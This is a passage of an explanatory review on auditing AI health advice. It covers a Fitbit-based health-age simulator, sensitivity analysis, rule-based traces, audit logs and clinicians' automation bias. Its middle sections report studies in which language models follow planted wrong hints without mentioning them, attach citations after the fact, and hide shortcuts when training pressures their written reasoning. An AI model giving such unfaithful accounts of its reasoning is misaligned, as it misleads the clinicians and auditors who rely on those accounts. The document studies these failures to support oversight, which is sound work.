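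In a model that also included age, sex and body mass index, one extra year of health age was associated with a 2% higher rate of diagnosis. One extra year of actual age was associated with the same increase, so "years" is a reasonable unit for comparing people. However, 2% is much less than the figure of about 10% built into the formula. Adding the score to age, sex and body mass index only slightly improved the model's ability to rank people by risk, from 0.649 to 0.654 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

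### What the simulator adds

The simulator, SensorWM, was trained on data from 96,957 Fitbit users. It treats steps, sleep and minutes of cardio exercise as actions a person can choose, and predicts how measurements such as resting heart rate will change from week to week. To estimate the benefit of walking more, the system starts from the person's recent history and simulates 12 weeks twice, once with current habits and once with more steps. The estimate is the difference between the two final health ages.

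Steps are both an action and part of the score, so some of the projected gain comes directly from the formula. For a patient who walks 7,200 steps a day, adding 1,000 steps lowers the health age by 0.61 years even if the simulator predicts no change in the body. For the 29-year-old, more steps don't directly lower the health age because the formula stops counting at 9,000. Sleep works the same way. Each additional hour, up to a total of six, lowers the health age by 1.6 years.

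Resting heart rate is the only one of the score's four measures that clearly describes the body's response, since the other three mostly record what the person does. Lowering it from 70 to 60 beats per minute changes the score by 0.54 years, slightly less than walking 1,000 more steps does. A clinician who wants to know the simulated effect on the body will therefore learn more from the projected heart rate, which the system also reports, than from the score.

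The equation that drives the simulator has a peculiar consequence. SensorWM summarizes a person's condition each week as 128 numbers and predicts how they will change next:

next week's change = *F*(current condition, behavior) × latest change

The size of the projected response to walking depends on how much the two weeks used to start the simulation differed. If they were identical, which real weeks never are, the latest change and every predicted change would be zero, whatever the person did. If the patient had a cold in one of those weeks, the latest change would be large, and the projected benefit of walking could be large for that reason.

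In tests on people who weren't in its training data, SensorWM forecast most measurements well. It explained 88% of the variation in resting heart rate, compared with 70% for repeating the last known value. Part of its advantage may come from having data on each person's actual behavior during the weeks it was forecasting.

A more basic limit is that the test compares forecasts with what happened under the habits people chose. Suppose people who fall ill walk less and have a higher heart rate. A simulator that learned this pattern would correctly forecast a higher heart rate in weeks with few steps. It would also project a lower heart rate for a higher step count, even if walking had no effect on heart rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the projections are observational associations that don't guarantee a causal effect, and they name changes in diet, medication, illness and stress as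 possible confounders.

The system next ranks the possible changes by projected gain and effort:

ranking score = projected gain / (1 + effort)

Effort depends on the size of the change relative to the person's usual variation. If the patient's weekly step average has a standard deviation of 1,000, adding 1,000 steps has an effort of 1, and a gain of 0.61 years gives a ranking score of 0.31. With a standard deviation of 500, the effort is 4 and the score falls to 0.12. Regular habits therefore raise the effort but don't change the predicted benefit. This is more sensible than PerCaM-Health's calculation, which predicts a larger benefit for people with regular habits.

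The system drops any option with a projected gain of 0.1 years or less. For someone who walks fewer than 9,000 steps a day, about 165 extra daily steps are enough to pass this filter through the formula alone, so passing it isn't evidence of a meaningful health benefit.

### What the expert reviewers could judge

Lee and colleagues tested the coaching plans on 50 participants. For each participant, a language model wrote one plan using the health age and projections, and another using only the person's wearable history. One participant was excluded because both plans had the same text. Five lifestyle coaches and five clinicians reviewed all 49 remaining pairs without being told which plan was which.

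| Judgement | Reviewers | With projections | Without projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better plan overall | Coaches | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| More likely to keep people going long term | Coaches | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| Exercise intensity is safe | Clinicians | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Claims about the body are correct | Clinicians | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Expected 12-week changes are plausible | Clinicians | 86.1% | 81.6% |
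| Plan compares new habits with current ones | Clinicians | 92.2% | 7.8% |

The differences in safety and accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The coaches' preference is clearer, with a majority of the five choosing the plan with projections in 43 of the 49 cases. Individual coaches varied, however. One chose it 53% of the time and another 98%.

The review was not fully blind, because only one plan in each pair contained a health age and projected gains. The largest advantage, in comparing two futures, was also close to automatic, because the model that wrote the other plan received no information about them. The results are good evidence that coaches like plans with projected numbers, but they can't show that the numbers are right. Nobody followed either plan, so the reviewers had no outcomes to compare with the projections.

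For people with low activity, short sleep and a high body mass index, some plans projected a health age 4 to 5 years lower after 12 weeks. Clinicians considered this too optimistic, with good reason. In this group, they rated 76% of plans with projections as plausible, compared with 82% of plans without them.

The formula can produce gains of this size without any change in the body. The ten people reviewed in this group averaged about 3,400 steps a day and 5.3 hours of sleep. For someone with those averages and 115 active minutes a week, the score would change as follows:

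- 3,000 more steps a day: 1.8 years lower
- sleeping 6 hours instead of 5.3: 1.1 years lower
- 130 more active minutes a week: 1.9 years lower

That totals 4.8 years with no change in resting heart rate. Lee and colleagues also defined the patient groups with an unweighted version of the score, in which 1,000 steps count for 1.28 years. If the plans used that version too, the extra steps and sleep alone would count for about 5 years. A person can change these habits within 12 weeks, but the hazard ratios come from studies that followed people for much longer, and there is no evidence that disease risk falls as quickly as the score.

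An automated review of 2,613 pairs favored the plans with projections even more strongly, at 98.2%. The main judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had also written the plans. Its instructions were to accept clearly presented projections as legitimate and not count them as invented numbers, so this result adds little evidence about whether the projections are accurate.

The instructions for writing the plans also make the numbers harder to trace. They require the exact gain in health age and heart rate from each option, but forbid the words "simulation", "model" and "counterfactual" to avoid jargon. Plain language is reasonable in a plan for the public, but if a patient brought the plan to an appointment, the clinician would see "2.3 years younger" with no sign that it came from a simulator. A short phrase such as "our computer estimate, based on other Fitbit users" would be just as easy to read.

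### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Analysts can't adjust for a factor that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a version that needs only an estimate and its confidence interval. The reader takes the end of the interval closest to "no effect" and asks whether unmeasured factors could produce a difference of that size if the treatment did nothing.

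They apply it to several well-known studies, including these three:

| Observational finding | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Hidden factors would have to | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine in pregnancy and low birth weight | 2.3 times the risk (1.1 to 5.2) | Raise the risk 1.1 times | A trial that replaced coffee with decaffeinated coffee found no effect on birth weight |
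| Smoking and death from lung cancer | 9.2 times the rate (5.0 to 18.3) | Raise the rate 5 times | Smoking causes lung cancer, and a gene variant linked to both raises the odds only 1.7 times |
| Vitamin C and survival with terminal cancer | 160 days longer (100 to 220) | Add 100 days of survival | Randomized trials found no effect |

The vitamin C study shows why a large effect isn't enough to rule out a hidden factor. Such a factor could plausibly explain 100 days of survival, because the researchers hadn't accounted for the stage of the disease. A reviewer at the National Cancer Institute also found evidence that doctors had classed the vitamin C patients as terminal much earlier in their illness than the other patients.

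A small effect can also be convincing if chance largely decided who was exposed. In another of Zhang and Small's examples, people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier were more likely to be depressed than similar people who hadn't. The low end of the interval for this difference was only 6 percentage points. But the study included only crashes for which the driver in the family wasn't responsible, and it is hard to think of a hidden factor that would both cause such crashes and lead to depression years later.

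The cohort result in the walking trace looks more like the caffeine study. Each extra 1,000 steps was associated with 13% lower odds of dysglycemia. Even without allowing for statistical uncertainty, hidden factors would only have to raise the odds about 1.15 times for people who walked 1,000 steps less to explain this association. Diet or early illness could plausibly have that effect.

The same check works for the patient's own estimate. Suppose the interval around "3 mg/dL lower" runs from 1 to 5 mg/dL lower. To explain the estimate, a hidden factor would need to account for a difference of 1 mg/dL per 1,000 steps. In the two weeks of readings described earlier, the three days with a cold produced an apparent benefit of 2.6 mg/dL per 1,000 steps when walking had no visible effect, so the clinician already knows of one factor strong enough.

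When it's hard to judge whether a hidden factor of a given strength is plausible, Zhang and Small suggest comparing it with a factor the study did measure. In their example, a study found that girls who had lost a brother or sister completed 0.52 fewer years of education. The hidden factor is whether the sibling who died was disabled, which the study didn't record. One factor it did record, whether the mother gave birth as a teenager, was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If the sibling's disability mattered no more than that, it couldn't explain the whole 0.52. But the comparison is inconclusive once the uncertainty in both figures is included, because the effect of teenage birth could be as large as 0.38 years and the effect of the death as small as 0.34.

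For the patient with the step counter, sleep could serve as the comparison. Suppose the model estimates that a bad night's sleep raises glucose by 5 mg/dL, and suppose a stressful day, which nobody recorded, raises it by the same amount. If 80% of the quiet days but only 20% of the active ones were stressful, stress alone would make average glucose 5 × 0.6 = 3 mg/dL higher on quiet days. If the active days had 1,000 more steps than the quiet ones, this difference would equal the entire estimated benefit of the extra walking.

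Other methods rely more on computation but still need human judgement. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) calculates the smallest amount of confounding that would make an average effect of zero possible. A low value means the evidence is fragile, although the effect may still be real. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to Bayesian methods, explains how to assign a probability distribution to the strength of a hidden factor and carry that uncertainty into the result. The data can't determine this strength, so the result depends on which values the analyst considers plausible. An auditor should be able to see which values the analyst chose and why.

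### What the estimate should come with

"3 mg/dL lower" gives a clinician almost nothing to question. With a few additions, the same line of the trace could read:

- **Estimate:** average glucose next week 3 mg/dL lower with 1,000 more steps a day than with current habits.
- **Range:** 1 to 5 mg/dL lower on average for similar patients. For this patient, anywhere from 10 lower to 4 higher.
- **Based on:** 400 people of similar age and glucose, none with a recorded foot problem.
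- **Assumes:** no illness or change in diet or medication that affects both walking and glucose.
- **Sensitivity:** a hidden factor worth 1 mg/dL per 1,000 steps could explain the result. Steps were unusually low on days 6 to 8.

The narrower of the two ranges reflects uncertainty about the average, and more data would shrink it. The wider one also covers differences between patients and between weeks, so it would remain wide even with data from a million people. A system that showed only the narrower range would make the advice look more certain for this patient than it is. Both ranges depend on the stated assumptions, and strong confounding could put the true effect outside them.

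For a score such as health age, the trace should also show how much of the projected gain comes from the formula itself. If the system projects that 1,000 more steps would lower health age by 0.8 years, the trace could show that 0.61 years come directly from the higher step count in the formula and 0.19 from predicted changes in other measures. A clinician could then accept the advice to walk more and still tell the patient not to expect to become most of a year younger.

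## Does the trace show what produced the recommendation?

A clinician can check whether the cohort study, the step counts and the estimate in the walking trace are right, but this doesn't show whether the system would have given different advice without them. Whether it would have is a question of faithfulness, and how to test that depends on how the system produces its trace.

| How the trace arises | What would show that it is faithful |
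|---|---|
| The system records each rule and value as it uses them | Rerunning the rules gives the same advice, and changing a recorded value changes the advice as the rules predict |
| Software attaches evidence to advice that a model has already formed | Removing or altering the evidence changes the advice |
| A language model writes an account of its reasoning | The account mentions whatever changed the answer, and editing the account changes the answer to match |

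### Traces that record the calculation

The rule-based engine that Das and colleagues built is the strongest example of a trace that is also the calculation. An existing program first compares each patient's findings with dengue, malaria and influenza. The engine then takes three separate facts about each finding from that program:

- **Availability:** whether the patient's data include the finding at all.
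- **Coverage:** how completely the data represent it, from 0 to 1.
- **Activation:** how strongly it matches the disease, from 0 to 1.

Fixed rules turn these facts into recommended actions. Slightly simplified, three of the rules are:

- If a warning sign has an activation of at least 0.50, recommend urgent review.
- If no warning sign does, and coverage for the disease as a whole is below 0.80, recommend supportive care.
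- If the data lack a critical finding and the engine's policy lists a test for it, recommend that test.

For each step, the engine saves the facts it started from, the name of the rule it applied, the conclusion and a reason. Suppose a patient has no result for NS1, a dengue protein that a blood test can detect. The record shows that this evidence is missing, that the policy lists an NS1 test, and that the engine therefore recommended the test under the confirmation rule. The engine can recommend only tests listed in the policy, which clinicians reviewed.

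Anyone who has the saved facts and the rules can replay a recommendation. Das and colleagues did this with 90 traces, covering 30 patients and three diseases. They replayed each trace twice, once with the correct facts and once with incomplete findings relabeled as missing. The replayed actions matched the engine's output every time, including all 40 actions that the relabeling added or removed.

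In ten of the dengue traces, an auditor can see which label changed, which rule stopped applying and which recommended action disappeared. The patients' data only partly represented hemoconcentration (abnormally concentrated blood), which is a warning sign. With the correct label, the engine recommended urgent review. With the label "missing", the warning rule no longer applied, so the engine fell back on the rule for low coverage and recommended fluids and rest. PerCaM-Health's faithfulness score, by contrast, only measures whether an explanation mentions the right items.

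In another comparison, Das and colleagues hid the label for partly represented findings. The text of all 90 reports changed, but none of the actions did. An auditor comparing two versions of a system therefore has to compare their actions as well as their explanations.

The wider audit covered 11,289 patients:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence rows that link to an existing source file | 1,715,928 of 1,715,928 |
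| Evidence rows whose records agree on whether a finding was available | 1,703,811 of 1,715,928 (99.29%) |
| Patients rerun from start to finish who passed every check | 30 of 30 |
| Planted faults that the checking software caught | 450 of 450 |
| Unaltered traces that it accepted | 90 of 90 |

The 12,117 disagreements came from five recurring conflicts in terminology, not from random corruption. There were five kinds of planted fault, such as a false patient value or a rule that doesn't exist, so the perfect score may not hold for other kinds.

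Das and colleagues claim only structural auditability, meaning that the records are complete and consistent enough to inspect. They did not test whether the rules express the intended medicine or whether the advice helps patients. Their caution is justified because a trace could pass every check and still lead to bad care. For example, if the data wrongly showed that a patient had already received an NS1 test, the engine would not recommend one, and the trace would show no error.

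The trace also has gaps. It starts after the earlier program has calculated the activation scores, so it doesn't show how they were calculated. Some steps save at most eight findings, and one omits the numerical condition it tested. Das and colleagues call the records partial for this reason, although they also call them "proof".

A system that reads free text can also make errors before it applies any rules. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a 2026 paper, describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the patient's chart into formal conditions, and a solver decides whether the patient qualifies. To test a stated reason for exclusion, the researchers rewrote the chart to remove that reason and checked whether the decision changed. Failures came mainly from errors in rewriting or translating the chart,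 not from a mismatch between the stated reason and the solver's decision. In the walking example, a rule about foot ulcers would not help if the language model had read "not healed" as "healed".

### Evidence that arrives after the answer

A citation can support a sentence without having shaped it. For example, a language model may recommend walking based on its training, then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and estimated that it affected up to 57% of citations in its tests. Reading the source won't reveal the problem, because the source does support the sentence.

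By changing what the model reads, researchers can sometimes detect that a cited passage didn't produce the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model five passages and asked it to cite one for every sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which contained nothing about him except the four planted words.

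Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on web pages. Three versions of the model with extra training in finding correct answers did no better overall. All the models had instructions to use only the passages provided. Alu and Oluwadare want to constrain their system's model to reason only from retrieved sources, but these results suggest that instructing it to do so would not be enough.

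Khan and Bhuyan also show that such tests can mislead without a comparison in which the input is unchanged. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the planted words do not explain the high rate.

A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, because the model may have written the answer from memory and then chosen the source that best matched it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers can't settle this from inputs and outputs alone and have to examine the model's internal computation. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had done so.

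A hospital could still run a rough test by removing the cohort study from the system's library. If the advice stays the same, the study wasn't necessary, although it may have contributed alongside other studies with similar findings. The hospital would learn more by removing every study that supports walking, or by replacing those studies, on a test system, with altered versions that report no benefit.

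### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, in what researchers call a chain of thought. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced an answer, researchers often add a hint to the question. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 medical exam questions with incorrect hints such as "The correct answer is option B".

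| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | Almost never |

A clinical equivalent would be a referral letter that gives the wrong diagnosis. A clinician who read the model's explanation would often see a medical argument for that diagnosis and no sign that the model took the diagnosis from the letter.

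How often models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer varies greatly by model and type of hint. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven types of hint on 1,804 medical questions. When a hint changed the answer, QwQ-32B acknowledged it up to 84% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 20% to 30% of the time. On average, models acknowledged fewer than 10% of hints that referred to their own earlier answers. A system that reads last week's recommendation before writing this week's could have the same problem.

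Explanations can also omit facts about the patient that affected the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimated how much each fact in a medical question affected a model's answer. In one example, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it.

Outside medicine, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found that they acknowledged 40% to 90% of the hints that influenced their answers. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Many products show users only the final answer, so a clinician may not see an acknowledgment even when the model wrote one. Training may also make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training pressure on a model's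 written reasoning coincided with a rise in unmentioned shortcuts from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The hint might change what the model treats as true, and the written steps might then accurately show how the model got from there to its answer. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false explanation, but the clinician with the misleading referral letter still needs to know where the diagnosis came from.

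### Do the stated reasons affect the answer?

Other tests remove a stated reason and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues deleted the part of the question behind each reasoning step, one step at a time, and only about 10% of deletions changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six mostly small models, in which 23% of the clinical concepts the models cited were necessary for the answer.

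These figures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear, because good advice often has several sufficient reasons. Raised glucose, a low step count and high blood pressure could each justify advice to walk more. Deleting one would leave the advice unchanged, even if the system had used all three. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their test gives a lower bound because it removes only one step at a time.

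They also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but deletions slightly reduced overall accuracy for all three models. The comparison is misleading because the rate of improvement was calculated among questions the model had answered wrongly, and the rate of harm among those it had answered correctly. ChatGPT-5 got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its rate of improvement comes from only eight questions.

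Chance may affect Bolla and colleagues' result in the opposite direction, making some reasons look necessary when they weren't. Their models gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs when asked the same question repeatedly, so some answers would have changed even if nothing had been deleted. The score doesn't correct for these changes. In the paper's example, "DiGeorge syndrome" counts as a necessary reason even though the question as printed doesn't mention it.

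There is better evidence that written reasoning can affect answers. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) had two medical models write their reasoning about scans and X-rays, then changed one detail, such as the severity of a finding, and made each model continue from the altered text. The answer changed to match in 74% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 62% for MedGemma. Swapping left and right had the least effect.

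This is compatible with the results on hints, because a model's answer can depend on what it has written even if the text omits an important influence. The text can also contain errors that don't affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes math problems in which a model made a mistake in one step and still reached the right answer, without writing down the correction. A clinician should therefore redo any dose calculation in a model's reasoning, since a correct final dose doesn't mean that the steps are right.

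### What an audit log has to keep

An auditor can run tests like these only if the hospital has kept enough information to reconstruct the original situation.

| What to keep | What an auditor could find out about the walking advice |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a software update changed the advice |
| Inputs as they stood | Whether the system used Tuesday's original 3,000 steps or the corrected 6,000 |
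| Retrieved sources and their versions | Whether the system found the step-counter trials and left them out, or never found them |
| Output shown | Whether the clinician saw the note about low step counts on days 6 to 8 |
| Clinician's response | Whether the clinician accepted, changed or rejected the advice, and why |
| Protection against alteration | Whether anyone edited the record after a complaint |

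For a rule-based engine, the saved inputs and rules are enough to reproduce the advice. A language model may give a different answer on a second run, and its supplier may have withdrawn the version the clinician used. The stored output is then the only reliable record of what the clinician saw. If the supplier provides the model's full reasoning, the hospital should store that too, because it may include influences that the final answer omits.

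A common way to reveal alterations is to link the entries with hashes, the digital fingerprints described earlier. The hash of each entry depends on its content and on the previous hash:

*h*(*n*) = *H*( entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1) )

If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later hashes. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all of these hashes, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest one.

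Das and colleagues' engine has no such protection. Alu and Oluwadare propose it but have no prototype. They suggest a ledger that only approved organizations can write to, because public blockchains may be too slow for clinical use. Chang and Chang (2026) propose in *TRACE* that an AI system should write a record before making any lasting change, such as adopting a plan. Corrections would go into new entries, leaving the old ones intact. They compare the record to a flight recorder, which helps people investigate a crash, and they don't claim to have shown any improvement in performance.

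A log protected against alteration preserves whatever the system wrote, including its mistakes. If a language model's explanation doesn't mention the referral letter, the log will preserve that incomplete explanation. An auditor therefore needs the letter and everything else the model received.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

A clinician may not need to know how a system arrived at its advice if they can independently check the reasons it gives. A cohort study is just as informative if the software found it after the model had produced its recommendation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, supports this view. Step-by-step explanations helped physicians more than lists of possible diagnoses did, apparently because they made it easier to judge whether the model was right.

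This defense holds for explanations whose claims a clinician can check, provided they leave out nothing that matters to the decision. Suppose a note saying "no foot problems" was misfiled in the record of a patient with an ulcer, and the system relied on it. The explanation mentions only raised glucose and the cohort study. Both are correct, so checking them would not lead the clinician to the misfiled note. Checking would also fail to reveal contrary evidence if a model generated its advice first and then cited only evidence that supports it.

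The defense also fails for claims that have no source outside the system, such as "3 mg/dL lower". If a language model wrote that number without running the calculation in the trace, the number is unsupported, even if it looks reasonable.

An unfaithful trace also makes errors harder to correct across a hospital. If a journal retracts the cohort study and the hospital searches its logs for recommendations that cite it, the search will return advice that the study never influenced and miss advice that it influenced but that cites another paper. Deleting the study from the library may not change future advice, because the model may have learned the same claim in training.

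## Do clinicians decide better when they can inspect the evidence?

A trace can pass every test described so far without improving the clinician's decision. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians who treat skin disease. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then decided whether to change their own.

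The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 correct answers to wrong ones. But CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. If they had switched to CORA's answer whenever it was right and kept their own whenever it was wrong, they would have reached 94%.

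Inspecting the evidence should help a physician tell those situations apart. In this experiment it worked well only when the evidence looked weak:

| Situation | Physician saw support in at least one passage | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

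When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such passages often match the topic, such as the right disease or drug, but lack the fact needed to settle the question. Looking for support was still worthwhile, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support, compared with 66% of the others.

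The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the true rate behind the 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show that the citations caused the switching. The physicians rated the passages after reading CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. The physicians also had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, which is more checking than a busy clinic would allow.

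### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Studies of AI advice measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- **Trust:** how reliable or useful clinicians say the system is.
- **Agreement:** how often their final decision matches the advice.
- **Correct acceptance:** how often they follow advice that is right.
- **Correct rejection:** how often they refuse advice that is wrong.

Trust can rise without decisions improving. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes a diagnostic aid that seemed to make clinicians slightly more confident. They diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy. The coaches' preference for Google's plans with projected gains was also only an opinion, not evidence of better decisions.

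High agreement can also be misleading. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations like the walking advice, and 10 are wrong, perhaps because the patients have foot ulcers. A clinician decides correctly by accepting sound advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice accepted, out of 90 | 86 | 88 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Agreement with the system | 89 | 95 |
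| Correct decisions | 93 | 91 |

A hospital that measured only agreement would call this trace a success, although it lowered accuracy. The change in the number of correct decisions is

90 × (rise in acceptance of sound advice) − 10 × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

where each rise is a change in a proportion. Sound advice is nine times as common here, so accuracy falls only if acceptance of wrong advice rises more than nine times as much. That can easily happen when clinicians already accept nearly all the sound advice and have little left to gain. CORA's physicians had far more to gain, which is why their average improved even though many of them fell for its mistakes.

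Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as refusing sound advice, total harm in the example rises from 4 + (3 × 10) = 34 units without the trace to 2 + (7 × 10) = 72 with it, while accuracy drops by only two points.

Rejecting AI advice too often can also be a bigger problem than accepting it too often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. They then accepted its diagnosis in 79% of these, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct, compared with 32% when they rejected it. A trace that only made these clinicians more skeptical would probably have done harm.

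### Automation bias with language models

Training alone does not protect physicians from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

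Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and gave the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% and 76.1% for those given flawed suggestions. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Because the suggestions came without cited evidence, the trial can't show whether a trace would have helped.

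Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it.

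*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested two structured workflows in which 70 clinicians received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both workflows improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

The damage from automation bias varies by setting. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This low overall rate is reassuring for the hospital, but the model was wrong in only 120 readings. Harm occurred in about one in ten of those, and a less accurate model would create more opportunities for it.

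In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a study of real consultations, researchers could do little better than chance at telling from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with the visit. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ detectably between visits with and without the chatbot. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, though comparing whole groups of notes could miss a few serious errors.

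### Earlier experiments with explanations

Researchers had tested several kinds of explanation before language models became common in clinics. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients and compared their choices with those of experts. The recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower when clinicians saw wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations than when they saw no recommendation.

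*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger randomized experiment, in which 457 hospital clinicians reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so a highlight in an irrelevant place could have warned the clinician.

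Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction with image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and even that could be due to chance.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Myura Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors saw either no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI dose, or an AI dose with an explanation of which patient features mattered most. The AI strongly influenced the prescriptions, but adding the explanation made no further difference. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness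 did not predict how much it influenced them.

A follow-up study tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but gave the explanations no more attention when the recommendation was unsafe. They seem to have noticed that something was odd without using the explanation to identify it.

Counting how often clinicians agree with advice can also miss how they use it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud about AI recommendations for sepsis. Explanations generally raised confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored the advice or relied on it, but others weighed it against their own plan or adopted only part of it. A clinician could likewise adopt part of the walking advice, agreeing that the patient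 should be more active but starting with 300 steps.

*Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (Qian Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the prototype closest to today's cited AI answers. Yang and colleagues observed that clinicians often check each other's suggestions against published studies, and they built a tool that used GPT-3 to show literature for and against an AI suggestion. Clinicians from three disease areas responded well to it, but this was a design study and did not establish whether they made more accurate decisions.

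### How often do clinicians open the sources?

CORA's physicians had to look at every passage, but clinicians using ordinary software can skip passages. Most of the doctors interviewed for an NBC News report on OpenEvidence said they opened the sources only after an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. A clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open an explanation only if the AI's risk estimate differed from their own.

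This habit saves time, but it catches only errors that look strange, like the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. Few clinicians would open the cohort study behind the walking advice, because they already expect walking to help.

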